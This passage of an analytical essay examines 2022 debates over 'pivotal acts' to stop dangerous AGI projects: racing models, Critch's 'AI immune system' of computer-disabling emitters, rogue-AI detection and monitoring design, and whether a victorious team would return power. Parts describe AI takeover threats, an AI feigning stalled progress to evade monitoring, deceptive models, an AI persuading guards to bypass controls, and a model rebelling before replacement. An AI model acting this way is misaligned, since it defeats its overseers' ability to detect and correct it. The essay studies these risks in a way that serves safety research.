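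That is a large concession, because Critch had accused people of overlooking outside help and here allowed that the help might well never come. His position can still be reasonable. A person who expects a treaty to fail may work for it anyway if the alternative will probably fail too and does damage along the way. But defending the position this way requires the comparison of odds and downsides that Wentworth had asked for.

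Another commenter in the thread proposed a compromise in which a research group would develop safe AGI, try to convince governments to act, and keep a backup plan to shut down the other projects itself if governments did nothing. The commenter worried that the group might decide very early that governments had failed, which would turn the compromise into Idea B. Critch's objection to intentions also applies here, because a rival who hears about the backup plan has much the same reason to be afraid as if it were the main plan.

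### A model of the race

Critch's claim about racing has a mathematical counterpart that is nine years older. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, its skill at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
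- *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When it is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by taking a little more risk.
- *s* is a team's safety level, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, the loss a team suffers if a rival builds a safe AI before it does.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

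Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. Every team then chooses the same safety level:

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

With two teams, a *μ* of 0.5 and an *e* of 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 / (0.5 × 2) = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Neither team has a reason to change its level. If one cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by about 2 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.25 to it, because the AI is safe half the time and a safe AI of its own is worth 0.5 more than a rival's. The expected gain is therefore 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI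 is now 0.01 less safe, so it has an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which cancels the gain.

Now suppose each team learns that the other will destroy its hardware if it wins, and that this raises *e* to 1. The same cut in safety now gains a team 0.01 and still loses it only 0.005, so both teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.25. The chance of disaster rises to 75 percent even though neither team has become less skilled or less afraid of disaster. This example illustrates Critch's point, although the increase in *e* is invented.

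The model also has versions in which teams know more about each other. For two teams with *μ* at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

Greater enmity makes every case worse. Knowledge is also worse than complete ignorance, which is a problem for Critch's alternative because a laboratory that shows senators what its AI can do will probably also show its rivals how far ahead it is. A private demonstration might avoid this, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Their practical advice is still close to Critch's. They suggest lowering enmity by building trust between groups and nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

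One commenter on Critch's post doubted that intending to carry out a pivotal act affects the race much, since incentives to race seemed ["over-determined already"](#). In the model, this means *e* is already close to 1. If a team's plan raises *e* from 0.95 to 1, safety falls only from about 0.26 to 0.25. The harm therefore depends on how hostile the teams were without the intention, and Critch's argument is strongest where rivals still trust each other a little.

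The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity, that no team sabotages another, and that teams can't agree to slow down together. It also has no government. A reader of the LessWrong thread *AI arms race* suggested to Stuart Armstrong, who helped create the model, that he add a regulator. Testing Critch's proposal that outsiders step in would require one.

The model also favors Critch by ending when somebody builds the first AI, so no later project can destroy the world and a pivotal act can't do any good. Suppose instead that when the first AI is safe and nobody carries out a pivotal act, a later project destroys the world with probability *q*. This shrinks the value of every good outcome in the same proportion, so the teams choose the same safety levels as before. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.5 × (1 − *q*) with enmity at 0.5 and no pivotal act, and 0.25 with enmity at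 1 and a pivotal act that always works.

The two chances are equal when *q* is 50 percent. If *q* is 90 percent, as a pessimist like Yudkowsky might think, humanity has a 5 percent chance without the act and 25 percent with it, so the plan improves the odds despite the extra racing. If regulation brings *q* down to 20 percent, the chances are 40 percent without the act and 25 percent with it. On these numbers, Critch could be right that the intention makes everyone less safe during the race, and Yudkowsky could still be right to want the act. They would have to settle how likely later projects are to kill everyone if no laboratory forcibly stops them, which depends largely on what governments do.

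### The OpenAI founders and an "AGI dictatorship"

Emails made public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how real founders reacted to the thought of a rival controlling AGI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. This is the first email in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AGI laboratory. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

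In 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing a new corporate structure, and Musk wanted to run it. In September, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected in an email, quoted by Futurism, that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Like Musk, they feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, so they argued that it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk create one.

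Musk replied that this was "the final straw". Transformer reports that, according to a Musk associate, Altman admitted he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the episode as a power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive. OpenAI says that Musk walked away when he didn't get majority ownership and full control, and that he started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

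This fits two of Critch's predictions. Fear of what a rival might do with AGI helped bring another competitor into the race, and a similar fear about a colleague damaged trust inside the team. In the race model, going from two teams to three lowers the safety level from 0.5 to 0.33 when *μ* and *e* are both 0.5 and no team's capability is known.

However, nobody in these emails accuses DeepMind of planning to disable other laboratories. Musk and Altman were already alarmed that it might win, which supports the commenter who thought the incentives to race were strong enough without anyone planning a pivotal act. A declared plan would have confirmed their fears, but the emails can't show how much difference it would have made. The founders were also fighting over money and job titles. The emails became public through a lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts, and each side had an interest in what readers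 saw.

The emails also qualify what Critch said about the laboratories. OpenAI's founders may never have planned a pivotal act, but they thought that whoever controlled the first AGI might control everyone else. They responded by arguing about shares and board seats, and outsiders had no vote in that either.

### How close this comes to a charge of solutionism

Critch never uses the word solutionism, but in places he comes close to describing the trap that Selbst and colleagues identify. He wrote that most of the people he had met who sincerely favored a forcible shutdown ["seemed not to have thought about"](#) how such plans affect a laboratory over time, the mistake of assuming that technologists must do everything themselves, or the chance of giving regulators better evidence. If he judged them correctly, they had fallen into the trap. His account is direct testimony that some people never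 seriously considered the political alternative. The writings of Yudkowsky and MIRI don't show that Yudkowsky or MIRI failed to consider it. But Critch is reporting his impression of unnamed opponents, and at least some of them did say that nobody else would act.

Critch's complaint otherwise differs from that of Selbst and colleagues, who warn that the best answer may involve no technology. Critch wanted humanity to build devices that burn out computers, and he expected technology companies to supply advice and infrastructure for regulation. He objected to one company doing all the work and making all the judgments. Nearly all his objections would also apply to an entirely human conspiracy to sabotage rival laboratories.

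A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the field's distrust of regulation came partly from the libertarian background of some of its founders, and that governments might be less slow and incompetent than people assumed. That background is a fair reason to examine the pessimism about government more closely, but it can't show that the pessimism is wrong, because libertarians may notice real failures of government that other people excuse.

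Vance questioned whether anyone has to choose between technology and politics. She argued that someone with unlimited technical ability could align a godlike machine in a basement without political support, and that a dictator who had already taken over the world would need no technical ability. She thought neither case plausible, so any realistic strategy needs both abilities, with more of one making up for less of the other. Critch liked this and replied that technical ability helps more with doing good unilaterally, while political ability helps more with respecting other people's boundaries and consent.

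His reply points to a limit of her comparison. A plan that relies on a brilliant machine and one that relies on a broad agreement might have the same chance of success, but only the agreement has the consent of the people it restrains. Vance also objected to Critch's original phrase, "legitimate global regulatory efforts", because officials can use the word "legitimate" against anything they dislike. If somebody invents a COVID test, it is clearer to say that the test doesn't work, or that the regulator hasn't approved it, than to call it illegitimate. Critch called this his favorite piece of feedback and changed the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

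The new phrase is more exact, but a laboratory that wants to continue will not consent to closing, so any effective rule has to bind some people against their will. Critch needed to explain whose consent counts and how institutions acting separately could together produce a decisive change. He tried to supply part of that explanation in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* in June 2022.

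## The "AI immune system" and the dispute over acts and processes, June 2022

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, posted on 17 June, Critch kept the aim of the pivotal act and changed who carries it out. He still thought humanity was on a dangerous path and needed a large change of direction, but he objected to relying on a single agent for the whole change, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. He called the change a pivotal outcome. In a pivotal process, many institutions each contribute part of that change.

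### One network, two ways to build it

Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. The system also includes a network of non-nuclear devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the system on the world. If some companies designed and built the emitters and various states separately installed them on their own territory, it would be a pivotal process, even if the finished network were identical.

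The example is as technical as the acts Critch opposed, because a worldwide network for disabling computers is a selective version of "burn all GPUs". It differs in who acts and who has agreed to it. Under the process, the owner of a data center in Brazil would be subject to a Brazilian law, which Brazilians could repeal, rather than to the decision of a foreign laboratory, as under the act. A cautious government could also watch its neighbor's emitters for a year before installing its own.

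Critch wrote that the example needed many more details and improvements to be adequate, and asked readers to assume that it would work so that he could discuss how to bring it about. He claimed only that a process is safer and more practical to aim for than an act, and didn't predict that humanity would solve the coordination problems.

He thought it safer because institutions can make the change piece by piece rather than across the whole world at once. He admitted that an outcome is usually harder to reach through many actors, but thought this case was different because a laboratory planning a pivotal act keeps alarming everyone else. He also expanded his earlier warning about hostile recruits, adding that one might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company for the greater good.

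Critch accepted the claim in *AGI Ruin* that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act, but unlike Yudkowsky, he concluded from it that no single group should try to gather so much power.

One commenter thought the laboratory's intentions hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI could tell its owners whether to act alone or with others, and a laboratory that started with the wrong preference would change its mind. This argument assumes that the laboratory knows its AGI is aligned, and it doesn't address the fear rivals may feel years before the AGI is built. It would also leave the choice between force and politics to the AGI. A second commenter pointed out that a process might finish before anybody builds an autonomous AGI. The first replied that a Manhattan Project for the technical problem had a much better chance than any such process.

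### Who would watch the computers

Yudkowsky asked Critch who would run the emitters and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what violence Critch imagined against countries that refused, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". A plan easily sounds milder when its author leaves such things vague, so nobody could judge whether Critch's plan was less frightening until he gave more detail.

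The network would not necessarily need a world dictatorship, as Yudkowsky assumed in his questions. International inspectors have monitored nuclear plants in most countries for decades without governing any of them. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and all four have nuclear weapons. A rogue AI could copy itself to computers in any country that stayed out, so the immune system would need better coverage than the nuclear inspectors have achieved. Critch didn't say what should happen to a country that refuses, but Yudkowsky was not in a strong position to demand details because he had never named the act he preferred.

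A security engineer in the thread raised a practical version of the same problem, asking what a system based in the United States would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. The engineer thought that a non-nuclear pulse weapon still needs an explosive warhead, which would make each emitter a kind of missile. That isn't always true, since the US Air Force tested a device in 2012 that disables computers with microwaves and doesn't explode. But that device flew on a missile, so using it abroad would raise the same question. Emitters already installed inside the data centers would avoid the need for a missile, but only where the owners or their governments had allowed them.

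The engineer also worked out how to protect the monitoring system from hackers:

1. Many separate computers inspect internet traffic, so that an attacker can't disable the system by overloading one of them.
2. A computer that sees something suspicious reports it through a simple attached device, which can send only a fixed form with a few fields. A hacker who takes over the computer can fill in the form falsely but can't send anything else.
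3. The forms go to a central machine with no connection to the wider internet.
4. Each computer also sends a regular signal, perhaps 100 times a second, so the central machine notices if one stops working.
5. People review every alarm before the system acts on it.

This answers some of the worry about hacking, but not the harder problem of recognizing a rogue AI. The engineer doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any particular behavior. Another commenter set out four possibilities. An imprecise detector will shut down everything if it triggers easily, and will miss a rogue AI if it doesn't. A precise detector that nobody updates has to work from the start on AIs that don't exist yet. If programmers do keep updating it, an attacker can target them and their updates.

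Even a very good detector would make mistakes. Suppose it checks a million computer networks once a day and wrongly flags one in a million. It would target an innocent owner's equipment about once a day. Requiring stronger evidence would spare some of these owners but miss more rogue AIs. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but deciding how many wrecked businesses to accept for one fewer missed AI is a political choice. An advantage of Critch's process is that several governments could each make that choice for their own territory, but a lax threshold in one country would endanger all the others.

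Another reader suspected that people who favor pivotal acts mainly doubt that any process can reach a pivotal outcome. The act usually proposed would leave nobody else with the hardware to build an AGI. The reader knew of no process with an equally concrete result and was unsure whether the immune system was achievable or sufficient. The general advantages of acting together matter little until somebody describes a joint plan that would work.

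### Bensinger's objections

Rob Bensinger was glad that Critch had introduced the idea of pivotal processes, and agreed that people should choose one if it was the most likely option to succeed. He objected to considering only processes.

Rather than melting GPUs, he preferred a pivotal act in which an AGI would build fast, accurate simulations of human brains and run thousands of copies of the best thinkers. The copies might be able to track AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. This goes beyond MIRI's earlier example of fifty uploaded researchers, who only had to think about alignment. It would destroy much less property than burning all GPUs, but it would give the copies a standing power to watch every laboratory and interfere with any of them.

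Bensinger gave four reasons for keeping acts under consideration. He guessed that something local and discrete would be necessary, even if less extreme than melting GPUs. The problem already left so few options that he didn't want to rule out more. Adding steps and participants could hide the part of a plan that is supposed to save the world, making its flaws harder to see. It could also turn a promising project into design by committee and slow it down until it failed.

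The worry about extra steps is more serious when every part of a plan must succeed than when one success is enough. If ten countries decide independently and each has a 90 percent chance of doing its part, a plan that needs all ten has only a 35 percent chance of success. A plan that needs just one of them has a 97 percent chance, even if each country's chance is only 30 percent. Critch's example contains both kinds of step, since one competent company is enough to invent a good emitter but nearly every country has to install it. Bensinger's criticism is therefore much stronger against the installation than against the research.

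Bensinger also noted that a choice can be "safer" because it is less likely to cause a disaster, or because a disaster from any cause is less likely to follow it. His example was the US block on early COVID-19 tests, which Yudkowsky had also cited. It prevented some harm from bad tests but allowed much more harm from the virus. Bensinger was mildly skeptical that renouncing pivotal acts would make AGI projects themselves less dangerous, and much more skeptical that it would make humanity safer overall. Critch had mainly argued about the dangers a project creates, so he still had to show that the world would be safer without the act.

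Bensinger supported peaceful ways of slowing AI research in general, but not ways of slowing a careful project once it was building its AGI. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without added delays, and thought any AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless somebody completed a pivotal act or process first. An unnecessary approval procedure might make the careful project lose its lead or tempt it to skip safety work. His argument is reasonable if everyone knows which project is careful. But every project will claim to be careful, and a regulator who doesn't know which one is has to slow all of them or none.

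### The cost of a stigma

Bensinger mainly objected that Critch was making pivotal acts harder to discuss. Critch had written that a laboratory pursuing a process wouldn't need staff who think like "villains", a word he took from John Wentworth. Bensinger thought people were already hiding their real views about AGI to sound normal, and that a norm against mentioning some of the available strategies would make this worse. He wanted capable people to debate pivotal acts openly, with probabilities and fallback plans.

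He argued that Critch should try to reduce the stigma against pivotal acts even if there were only a 10 percent chance that humanity would need one. The stigma, he said, would leave humanity unprepared if an act turned out to be the only way to survive.

A little algebra shows what this argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that a pivotal act is necessary. Let *x* be how much the stigma raises the chance of survival when an act isn't necessary, for example by calming the race between laboratories. Let *y* be how much it lowers the chance of survival when an act is necessary. On average, the stigma gains (1 − *p*)*x* and costs *py*, so it pays only if

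(1 − *p*)*x* > *py*, which means *x* > *y* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

| Chance that an act is necessary | The stigma pays if the gain *x* is more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 of *y* |
| 10% | 1/9 of *y* |
| 50% | *y* |
| 90% | 9 times *y* |

Suppose the stigma adds 1 percentage point to the chance of survival when no pivotal act is necessary and subtracts 20 points when one is. At Bensinger's 10 percent probability that an act is necessary, the expected gain is 0.9 points and the expected loss is 2, so the stigma does harm. At 2 percent, the gain is 0.98 and the loss is 0.4, so it helps. The gain and loss are equal at about 4.8 percent. People who agree that a pivotal act is unlikely to be necessary can therefore disagree about the stigma because their estimates differ by a few percentage points, and nobody can estimate the probability that precisely.

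The figure of 20 points also favors Bensinger's argument. A stigma can't lower the chance of a good outcome by more than the act's chance of working. If a team that needed to carry out a pivotal act had only a 2 percent chance of building an aligned AGI and using it well, *y* would be at most 2 points. At a *p* of 10 percent, the stigma would then do more good than harm if it added more than about 0.22 points in the other cases. Bensinger's argument depends on the act being reasonably likely to succeed as well as possibly necessary, and MIRI's pessimism about alignment makes that hard to claim.

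The calculation leaves out the possibility that, even where an act is necessary, stigma might stop a reckless team from attempting one with an unaligned AI. It also treats all stigma alike, although people can condemn planning something without condemning discussion of it. Scholars openly discuss when a nuclear first strike would make sense, but a private company that prepared one would horrify people. Critch could accept Bensinger's demand for open debate and still want laboratories to be ashamed of planning to attack their rivals.

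### Whether belief in sudden change drives the conclusion

Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems at Charles University in Prague, wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act". In a comment on Raemon's post, he called the concept a wrong-way reduction, meaning that it swaps a messy problem for a tidier but harder one. Bensinger defended the concept there.

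Kulveit's basic objection is that the concept of a pivotal act divides a continuous range of actions into two categories, which leads people to divide other things the same way. They begin to sort AIs into "strong" systems that can perform a pivotal act and "weak" systems that can't. Next, they sort tools for understanding AI into those that work on strong systems and those that work only on weak ones. After several such steps, planners think mostly in terms of these labels and overlook small improvements. It then seems natural to look for one heroic deed, such as sending out nanobots to destroy GPUs.

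He preferred to look for "steering forces", such as profit, culture or a useful piece of mathematics, which could pull developers in a good direction. If aligned systems also work better, for example, companies will want alignment for commercial reasons. He didn't claim this would be enough for safety.

In a comment on Critch's post, Kulveit gave the example of a process with an 80 percent chance of making 20 percent of AI developers a year take safety seriously. As he understood it, the definition of a pivotal act forbids even considering such a process. If the process works and each year wins over a fifth of the developers who are still careless, 67 percent of the initially careless developers will be careful after five years. This is a great success if the danger falls with the number of careless developers, but if one is enough to kill everyone, the remaining third can still do it. The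 value of the process therefore depends on how much danger a few careless developers pose, which the definition can't settle.

Four days before Critch's post, Kulveit had explained the deeper disagreement in *Continuity Assumptions*: whether AI would improve continuously, however fast, or in a sudden jump. He compared the two to a very steep slope and a cliff, which look alike from a distance, although someone on the slope can stop partway. If progress is continuous, there will be systems in between, such as one that reasons fairly generally and tries to deceive people but does it badly. Developers could test for deception throughout training, catch the clumsy attempts, try out remedies and slow down. Convincing examples would also persuade more people of the danger. Kulveit thought that a sudden jump would remove these chances, and that 13 of the numbered points in *AGI Ruin* rested largely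 on assuming one.

He warned that a slope doesn't guarantee safety. People might align individual AIs almost perfectly up to human level and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

A commenter on the essay asked what use the slope would be if an AI went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. The commenter expected even two years to be wasted, because there would be no easy fix and competition would prevent a pause. Kulveit replied that automatic monitoring could stop the training near the human level, and that developers might well have such monitoring in place after a smaller disaster. Another reader objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving, as some animals pretend to be injured.

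Another objection raised in the discussion doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. One commenter understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that AI will be able to kill everyone before it can help people carry out a pivotal act. If so, people would have to align a lethal system before it could help them, even if progress were perfectly smooth. Kulveit replied that they should keep to a path on which no single AI can ever kill everyone.

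In his exchange with Bensinger, Kulveit argued that MIRI's conclusions come from a taste for sudden change. Bensinger expected AI to become general suddenly, expected individual systems to jump in ability, and placed most of his hope in a sudden rescue. Kulveit thought these beliefs occurred together more often than they would if people reached them independently. He suspected that people start with a feeling for whether the world changes in jumps, perhaps from the kind of mathematics they like, and then mostly find arguments that support it. He added that people who think the danger is high would also favor gambles, because they have little to lose.

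Bensinger denied both. He compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, not a desperate roll of the dice. He said he had no general faith in jumps, just as someone who doubts that everything is purple has no general faith in non-purple things. He believed that AGI is an invention that starts to work at some moment, and that general intelligence is powerful because the same kinds of thinking are useful in many fields. For example, he thought it would be harder to build an excellent physicist who couldn't learn any chemistry than one who could. He argued that if these two beliefs imply that AGI is a sudden and enormous danger, people will have to act fast or die, so the need for a pivotal act follows without further assumptions.

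This is a good answer to the point about correlation, since beliefs also go together when one supports another. But the last step of Bensinger's argument doesn't follow, because a sudden danger calls for a sudden response only if nobody has prepared. A fire can spread through a hotel in minutes, and the best protection is still sprinklers installed years earlier. Critch's emitters are an attempt to prepare in this way. Bensinger could say that humanity won't prepare, but that is a forecast about politics and has little to do with how AGI works.

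By the end, the two men nearly agreed on procedure. Kulveit gave acts planned as pivotal a 2 to 5 percent chance of being the solution. Bensinger thought that if the future is saved, there is about the same chance that processes will save it. Bensinger proposed that each side publicly take the other's option seriously while stating such odds. Kulveit doubted that pivotal acts were the stigmatized option on LessWrong, where he thought people tended to dismiss gentler proposals as unworkable.

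### Defense without a pivotal act

A pivotal act is unnecessary if people with well-behaved AIs can protect the world from a badly behaved one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, examined this possibility in "What Does It Take to Defend the World against Out-of-Control AGIs?" (October 2022) and was pessimistic. The main reasons for doubt had already appeared that June in a comment on *Continuity Assumptions*.

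The comment lists what the defenders would have to prepare for before an uncontrolled AI became strong enough to attack: nanobots, an AI that tricks or hacks humanity into nuclear war, plagues, power grid failures, ecological collapse, the takeover of military hardware, and information warfare. Some defenses may be harder to build than the attacks. Several require countries to cooperate and to pay now for protection against a threat they may not believe in. The defenders also have to obey laws, which a rogue AI doesn't, and they can't fully trust their own AIs. Protecting nuclear weapons from hackers might mean giving an AI the source code of the computers that control them, and the commenter didn't expect any military to agree.

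The commenter thought humanity would probably survive the failure of any one of the seven defenses except the one against nanobots. If each defense has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that the nanobot defense holds and at most one of the others fails is about 80 percent. If each has a 70 percent chance, it is about 29 percent. The real odds could be worse, because governments that fail to cooperate against plagues will probably also fail to cooperate against hackers.

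An attacker can also choose its weapon. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that people need to strike first only if they can't realistically defend themselves. Even if nanotechnology favored the defender, the case for a pivotal act would remain, because a superintelligence would attack in some other way. Defenders therefore have to be strong wherever an attack could be fatal.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd argued that without a pivotal act, AGIs that obey their owners will spread to many owners, and whoever attacks first will probably win by hiding while their AGI improves itself. He later added that the first groups with AGI would probably foresee this and attempt a pivotal act. If he is right, a government that wants a process instead has to start it before any of these groups can act.

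A more hopeful reply is that governments and large companies will have better AIs than individuals do, and can use them to find a rogue AI and cut off its money and computers. The first rogue AIs may also be weak. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that a model which expects its developers to replace it within months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of success. If an early rebellion failed, it would give the defenders practice and evidence, much as Kulveit hoped, but this would help only if they used what they learned.

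RAND, an American policy research institute, has since published a paper arguing that practical safeguards could hold even against a superintelligence. The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* supports the aim of building such safeguards because they would work against anybody's AI, including one that a criminal or a hostile state had altered. But it criticizes the proposed safeguards as weak. One is to keep important computers off the internet, which didn't stop Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The commentary is more favorable to RAND's proposal to require several people to agree before anyone can bypass a control. If an AI has a 50 percent chance of persuading each guard, it has a 3 percent chance of persuading five in a row and a 0.1 percent chance of persuading ten. These figures hold only if the guards are independent,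 and a single forged order from their commander might fool all of them.

RAND has also studied something close to Critch's emitters. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet and specialized AI tools as emergency responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world. A high-altitude pulse normally comes from a nuclear explosion and can damage electronics across a region, so it is much cruder than the local devices Critch imagined. Vermeer chose options that somebody could, in principle, carry out unilaterally and at short notice, which makes them acts in Critch's sense.

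## Ending the danger and leaving the future open, Nate Soares's defence

A group able to stop every AGI project on Earth could probably decide much else about the future. Nate Soares addressed this worry in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), arguing that such a group should end the acute risk period and leave humanity's long-term choices open. If it can do both, ordinary politics can resume after the pivotal act.

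### Removing the deadline first

Soares agreed that, ideally, a competent worldwide collaboration would manage the arrival of AGI. He supported more modest efforts at coordination but thought a single global project was unattainable, so preventing the catastrophe would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He also expected a committee to handle the job badly, judging by how committees perform today.

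But he called it morally imperative that this small group not choose the values of the future. If the Romans had permanently fixed their morals two thousand years ago, he argued, slavery would presumably still be normal. He thought any company, government or nation, or even humanity as a whole, would do similar damage by fixing its values today.

Soares proposed that a group with an aligned AGI should first remove the danger from other AI projects, and make no lasting decisions before then. As long as some laboratory might soon destroy the world, the group has to decide quickly, and a hasty decision about the far future could be permanent. Removing the danger also removes the deadline. MIRI had included a "stable period" in its 2017 plan for the same purpose. Soares thought people could solve much of the problem "simply by choosing not to rush a solution".

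Soares didn't want the delay to last longer than necessary. He cited the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "long reflection" and suggested that uploaded people or aligned AIs could do much of the thinking, so that little calendar time would pass. That would shorten the emergency, but people with ordinary brains could hardly take part.

Soares gave several reasons to expect the handover to go well. Scientists have solved many hard problems when they had time. A team that had solved alignment would be unusually competent and sane, and he expected its members to be more willing than most people to give up their power. As far as he knew, every serious alignment researcher was already trying to avoid imposing personal values on the future.

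The points about character concern the researchers, who may not be the people in control. In June 1945 seven scientists from the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb before using it in war. The government dropped atomic bombs on two cities that August.

*What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, posted a day earlier, discussed how sure a team should be that its AGI is safe. Soares adopted Yudkowsky's limit from *AGI Ruin*, a 50 percent risk of mass death. He expected the real odds to be much better, because a team that could get the risk from a powerful AGI down to 50 percent would have solved most of alignment and could easily lower it further. One commenter asked whether the estimate would be the team's or that of a better-informed observer. Another pointed out that the people who bear a risk are seldom the ones who gain from it,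 as with coal miners and mine owners. Somebody has to judge when the odds are good enough to launch, and Soares's advice to postpone lasting decisions can't help with that judgment, because the launch has to come first and a failed launch is permanent.

### Whether a neutral procedure exists

Soares wanted to pass the long-term questions to a healthy process that allows for moral growth. In the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, one reader objected that any such process favors some values over others, and that whoever picks it is relying on their own values.

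The reader borrowed an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which several train lines share a track and then separate. People who follow different moral theories agree along the shared track, which represents ordinary life, but a superintelligence could carry humanity far past the point where the lines divide. The reader was comfortable with having to choose a line, but wanted Soares to admit that it was a choice.

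A defender of Soares replied that Soares had never wanted a future without human values, only that the operators not favor their own current values over other people's, or over the values those people would hold if they understood more. The defender expected people to come to agree on serious questions such as slavery, and thought they could settle matters of taste by living differently. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written essays on control and AGI, adds that some human values are about tolerance and making room for people who disagree.

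This defends a modest version of Soares's rule, in which a team can't avoid influencing the future but can refuse to give itself a special share of the influence. Soares also guessed that an AI carrying out his own extrapolated wishes would do almost the same as one carrying out humanity's, since he cares about fairness and about people choosing their own future. A commenter objected that people can't know what they would want after learning and thinking much more, because if they knew, they would want it already. Another commenter predicted that extrapolating their own wishes, their wife's, Joe Biden's and Vladimir Putin's would produce quite different results.

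Nobody can test these guesses today. Sharing the team's power would make little difference to the long-term result if Soares is right, but if he is wrong and the team keeps its power, everyone else may lose the future they would have chosen.

His later comments clarify what he meant by leaving the choice to humanity. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) included the principle that governance of AGI should be widely and fairly shared. In *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Soares replied that sharing access and governance widely in the short term "seems reckless and destructive". He compared giving everyone equal access to early AGI with putting a nuclear bomb in every household.

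Soares agreed that humanity should determine its own long-term future, but he took this to mean something like coherent extrapolated volition. He expected a bad result if everyone voted for a form of government and an AGI put the winner into effect. He also thought it would be dystopian to make people who run thousands of fast copies of their own brains obey the will of American taxpayers. These opinions may be sensible, but they concern who should govern whom in the far future, and a team that designed its handover around them would greatly influence the future it was supposed to leave open.

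### Whether anyone would hand the power back

Another commenter on the fingerprints post agreed that the group should return its power to humanity, but knew of nobody who could be trusted to do it. According to this commenter, most, and perhaps all, groups that seized power and promised to look after people have abused it horribly, and nearly all believed they were the good side. A security agency that understood the plan would at the very least detain the team. States and criminals would also try to steal the technology, so the kind scientists who built it probably wouldn't be the ones to use it.

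"Perhaps all" is too strong. In April 1974, army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship and promised to hold elections for a constituent assembly within a year. They held them exactly one year later, though a military council kept some constitutional powers until 1982. But the officers had publicly promised a date and an elected body, and political parties, crowds and rival officers could press them to keep their word. A team with the world's only AGI would face much less pressure, and Soares proposed neither a date for handing over power nor anyone to receive it.

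In 2018 Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "pretty much okay" with somebody giving Paul Christiano or Carl Shulman the keys to the universe, because he expected them to hand the keys back. He knew both men, but a government that had never met them would have no reason to rely on his judgment.

In the comments on Soares's earlier post, Rob Bensinger defended acting first. He argued that a fire department, though not a government, shouldn't put its methods to a vote while a building burns, and that people can give their views once the fire is out. He applied this only to stopping something that would soon kill everyone, not to other urgent aims such as ending cancer and hunger.

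The firefighter comparison fits the pivotal act better than the period afterwards. The commenter aogara had told Bensinger that safety is an ongoing process and can't come from a single system. Bensinger agreed, and said a pivotal act fails if it merely delays the catastrophe, so it has to begin an indefinite pause in the spread of AGI. Firefighters leave when the fire is out, but they would need a different kind of authority to stay in the house and stop the residents from ever lighting a stove.

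### The week after the act

Suppose a project with 200 employees has just disabled every other large AI data center in the world. Nobody has died, and its AGI does exactly what the directors ask. The directors sincerely intend to follow Soares and decide nothing about the long-term future. They still face these decisions almost at once:

| Decision | Why it can't wait | What Soares or his colleagues at MIRI said |
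|---|---|---|
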